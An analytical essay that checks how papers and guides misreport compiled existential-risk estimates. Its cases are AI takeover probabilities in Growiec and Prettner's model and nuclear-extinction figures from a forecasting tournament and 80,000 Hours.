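They tell readers that these inputs are only illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people listed. The warning is necessary because many different sets of inputs give the same total. Setting all four inputs to 0.5 gives 19%, which they put beside Bengio's 20%. Treating the arrival of transformative AI as certain and giving takeover a 30% chance can produce almost the same result, and they use those inputs for Amodei.

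They don't adjust the figures for differences in event or time horizon. In their introduction, p(doom) typically means human extinction within this century, but their formula also counts permanent disempowerment. They note that p₁ needs a time period, yet the table doesn't give one. They also say that their takeover scenarios exclude deliberate misuse, which Amodei's 10–25% estimate includes. Fitting the formula to his range therefore counts some of the risk he attributed to misuse as takeover risk.

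The table lists Yann LeCun at "< 0.01%", while the text above it says "a confident 0%". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts that Growiec and Prettner cite, gives "< 1%" in its reference to a 2023 post by LeCun. The choice makes a great difference to the inputs. Growiec and Prettner give LeCun's row a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and 1% for each of the other three steps, for a total of just under 0.01%. If they had started from "< 1%", they could have raised the chance of a takeover from 1% to 100%, left the rest alone, and still matched the listed value:

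0.5 × 1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.00995, or just under 1%

Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, no one has elicited expert estimates of the four inputs. That may be strictly true, but Ord and Bengio had each given 50% for something close to p₁, and Carlsmith had published a probability for every step of a similar argument. None of these figures matches p₁ to p₄ exactly, but they would have been a better starting point than working backwards from a total. Readers can't tell that such figures exist from a list that records only totals.

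In the surrounding text, Growiec and Prettner also name Sam Altman among industry leaders who have mentioned estimates of about 10–25%, although the remark of his that Wikipedia records contains no number. They write that Shane Legg "quotes 5-50%", using the present tense and his current job title, but he gave that range in 2011, in answer to a much narrower question. They give no source for either figure, so the figures may not have come from a list.

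By contrast, when they cite the forecasting site Metaculus, they state the event (extinction or near-extinction), the deadline (2100) and the date of the forecast (March 2026). They also repeat a warning that forecasters there may lean optimistic, so they evidently can report such details when a source supplies them.

### Do the listed figures affect the model's results?

They don't. After presenting the table, Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the true risk and turn to what the planner should tolerate. In the simplest case, the planner compares two worlds. In one, AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and growth is much faster, but with probability p₃ everyone dies at once. If W₀ is the total welfare of the slow world and W_A that of the fast world when all goes well, the planner is indifferent when

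W₀ = (1 − p₃) × W_A, so p₃ = 1 − W₀/W_A

The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which also sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With 30% growth after a takeover and a discount rate of 3% a year, the limits are:

| Risk aversion | Highest p₃ the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

In the text, Growiec and Prettner give the middle limit as 0.0028%, which is a hundred times too low. Their table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%, so somebody added a percent sign without moving the decimal point. Anyone who quotes the sentence instead of the table will repeat the mistake.

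A reader could also mistakenly compare the 0.28% limit with a row's total. The limit applies once AI has taken over, so the matching figure is p₃, which exceeds the limit in every row of the table. LeCun's p₃ is 1%, more than three times the limit, although his total is only 0.01%.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of risk aversion above 1. With risk aversion at 1.5, their argument that even a low risk justifies substantial spending on safety would hold after almost any correction to PauseAI's figures. At that value, the list supplies background and some memorable examples, and errors in its entries don't carry over into the argument.

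### The tournament's comparison table

The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar reason to cite other people's numbers, since it wanted to show how the nuclear forecasts from its 2022 tournament compared with earlier ones. Its table gives every forecast an outcome as well as a value, and a sentence above it warns that each forecast was of "a slightly different outcome". Besides the 1.58% labelled "Aird 2021", it contains:

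| Forecast | Outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction from all nuclear wars before 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament's nuclear experts | Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe via nuclear war by 2120 | 0.1% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | "Infinite impact" by 2115 | 0.005% |

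The institute concludes that its forecasters' predictions fall within the range of previous ones. Because the outcome each estimate covers is recorded, a reader can check whether this also holds for extinction alone. The top of the range, the 2008 survey's 1%, is already an estimate for extinction. The bottom, Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005%, also covers a collapse without recovery, so their figure for extinction alone can only be the same or lower. The tournament's two medians therefore still fall within the range.

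The table could explain more. It doesn't define "infinite impact", which means little to someone who hasn't read Pamlin and Armstrong. It also doesn't say that the tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, though an earlier part of the post does. The comparison leaves out the institute's parallel survey of college graduates, whose median of 2% is higher than any figure in the table. These faults are small, and none of them misleads readers about which event an estimate covers.

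### The range from 80,000 Hours

The summary of 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a guide for people choosing a career, gives a range of 0.005% to 1% for the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century. The two ends measure different events. The 0.005% is Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for extinction or unrecoverable collapse, while the 1% matches the 2008 survey's and Alexey Turchin's estimates for extinction.

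Here the mismatch, if anything, makes the range look too narrow. If the range covered only extinction, its low end would be 0.005% or less. If it covered existential catastrophe, its high end would be 1% or more, because the survey's respondents must have thought an existential catastrophe at least as likely as extinction.

Both ends are in Aird's database, and 80,000 Hours probably used it or his later nuclear database, though the guide's table credits only the original estimators. Of the table's eleven rows, four come from the tournament and one dates from 2024. The other six are all in the nuclear section of the May 2020 copy of Aird's spreadsheet. The arithmetic also fits. For Anders Sandberg's version of Denkenberger's model, 80,000 Hours prints an annual risk of 0.10% and a risk from 2024 to 2100 of 3.85%. Over those 77 years, 0.10% a year would come to 7.4%. Aird's figure of 0.051%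 gives

1 − (1 − 0.00051)^77 = 0.0385

So the calculation used 0.051%, and somebody rounded it to 0.1% for display, nearly doubling it. The same pattern appears in Denkenberger's own row, where the printed 20.04% follows from Aird's 0.29%, not the 0.30% beside it. The writers could have taken both numbers from the original models, but then it would be a coincidence that they picked the same six older sources as Aird.

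The 80,000 Hours guide leaves out one qualification in Aird's spreadsheet. Aird describes the quantity in these two rows as a reduction in "far future potential" per year, while 80,000 Hours labels the figures as annual probabilities of existential catastrophe. Aird also warns on his cover sheet that most estimates within a category "are not of exactly the same thing". 80,000 Hours gives a similar warning under its table, noting that many of the sources estimate only extinction, but does not repeat it beside the range in the summary.

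The range also leaves out several of the estimates that 80,000 Hours had found. Denkenberger's 20.04% and Sandberg's 3.85% are above the top, and Vasco Grilo's 2024 estimate is less than one in a billion by 2100. The guide doesn't explain these omissions. Its table is presented as "every estimate we could find", but it also lacks two from 80,000 Hours itself that are in Aird's spreadsheet. One is Ben Todd's 0.3% or more, and the other is the 0.6–6% that Aird calculated from Peter McIntyre's 2016 article on nuclear security. The organization may have dropped them because it had changed its mind, or because McIntyre never stated that range himself. Either way, readers of the new guide can't see that the organization's current guess of 0.01% is at least 60 times lower than Aird's reading of its earlier view.

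80,000 Hours doesn't base its guess on the range. It says it finds the tournament's forecasts the most informative, but its guess is lower than their medians because it doubts the more severe predictions of nuclear winter. It leaves Luke Oman's extinction estimate out of the table and quotes him instead, including the amount of black carbon he assumed, so readers can see what the estimate is conditional on.

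### How common are these errors?

The papers by Amadori and colleagues and by Growiec and Prettner show that figures from the lists do appear in published work without their qualifications. They can't show how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample of the works that cite a list. Nobody seems to have published a count of the works that take figures from these lists, or of those that get the figures wrong.

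A search of bibliographies would miss many writers who use the compilations. Growiec and Prettner credit PauseAI only in a footnote and a note under a table, and 80,000 Hours doesn't credit Aird at all. Searching for distinctive numbers might work better. Examples are the 3.85% and the 1% that the data feed *xrisk questions* gives for Christiano's 2019 estimate, which Aird lists as 10%. A writer who attributes that 1% to Christiano probably got it from the feed or something built on it.

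Even a complete count would need a comparison with writers who went to the original sources, because they make mistakes too. Growiec and Prettner cite Ord's book directly but describe his one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, although Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over about a century. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) also cites the book, and lists his figures for AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war in a table as probabilities of extinction. For a survey of 738 AI experts, the same table quotes the survey's full sentence instead of paraphrasing it, and so keeps the outcome that the experts judged, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".
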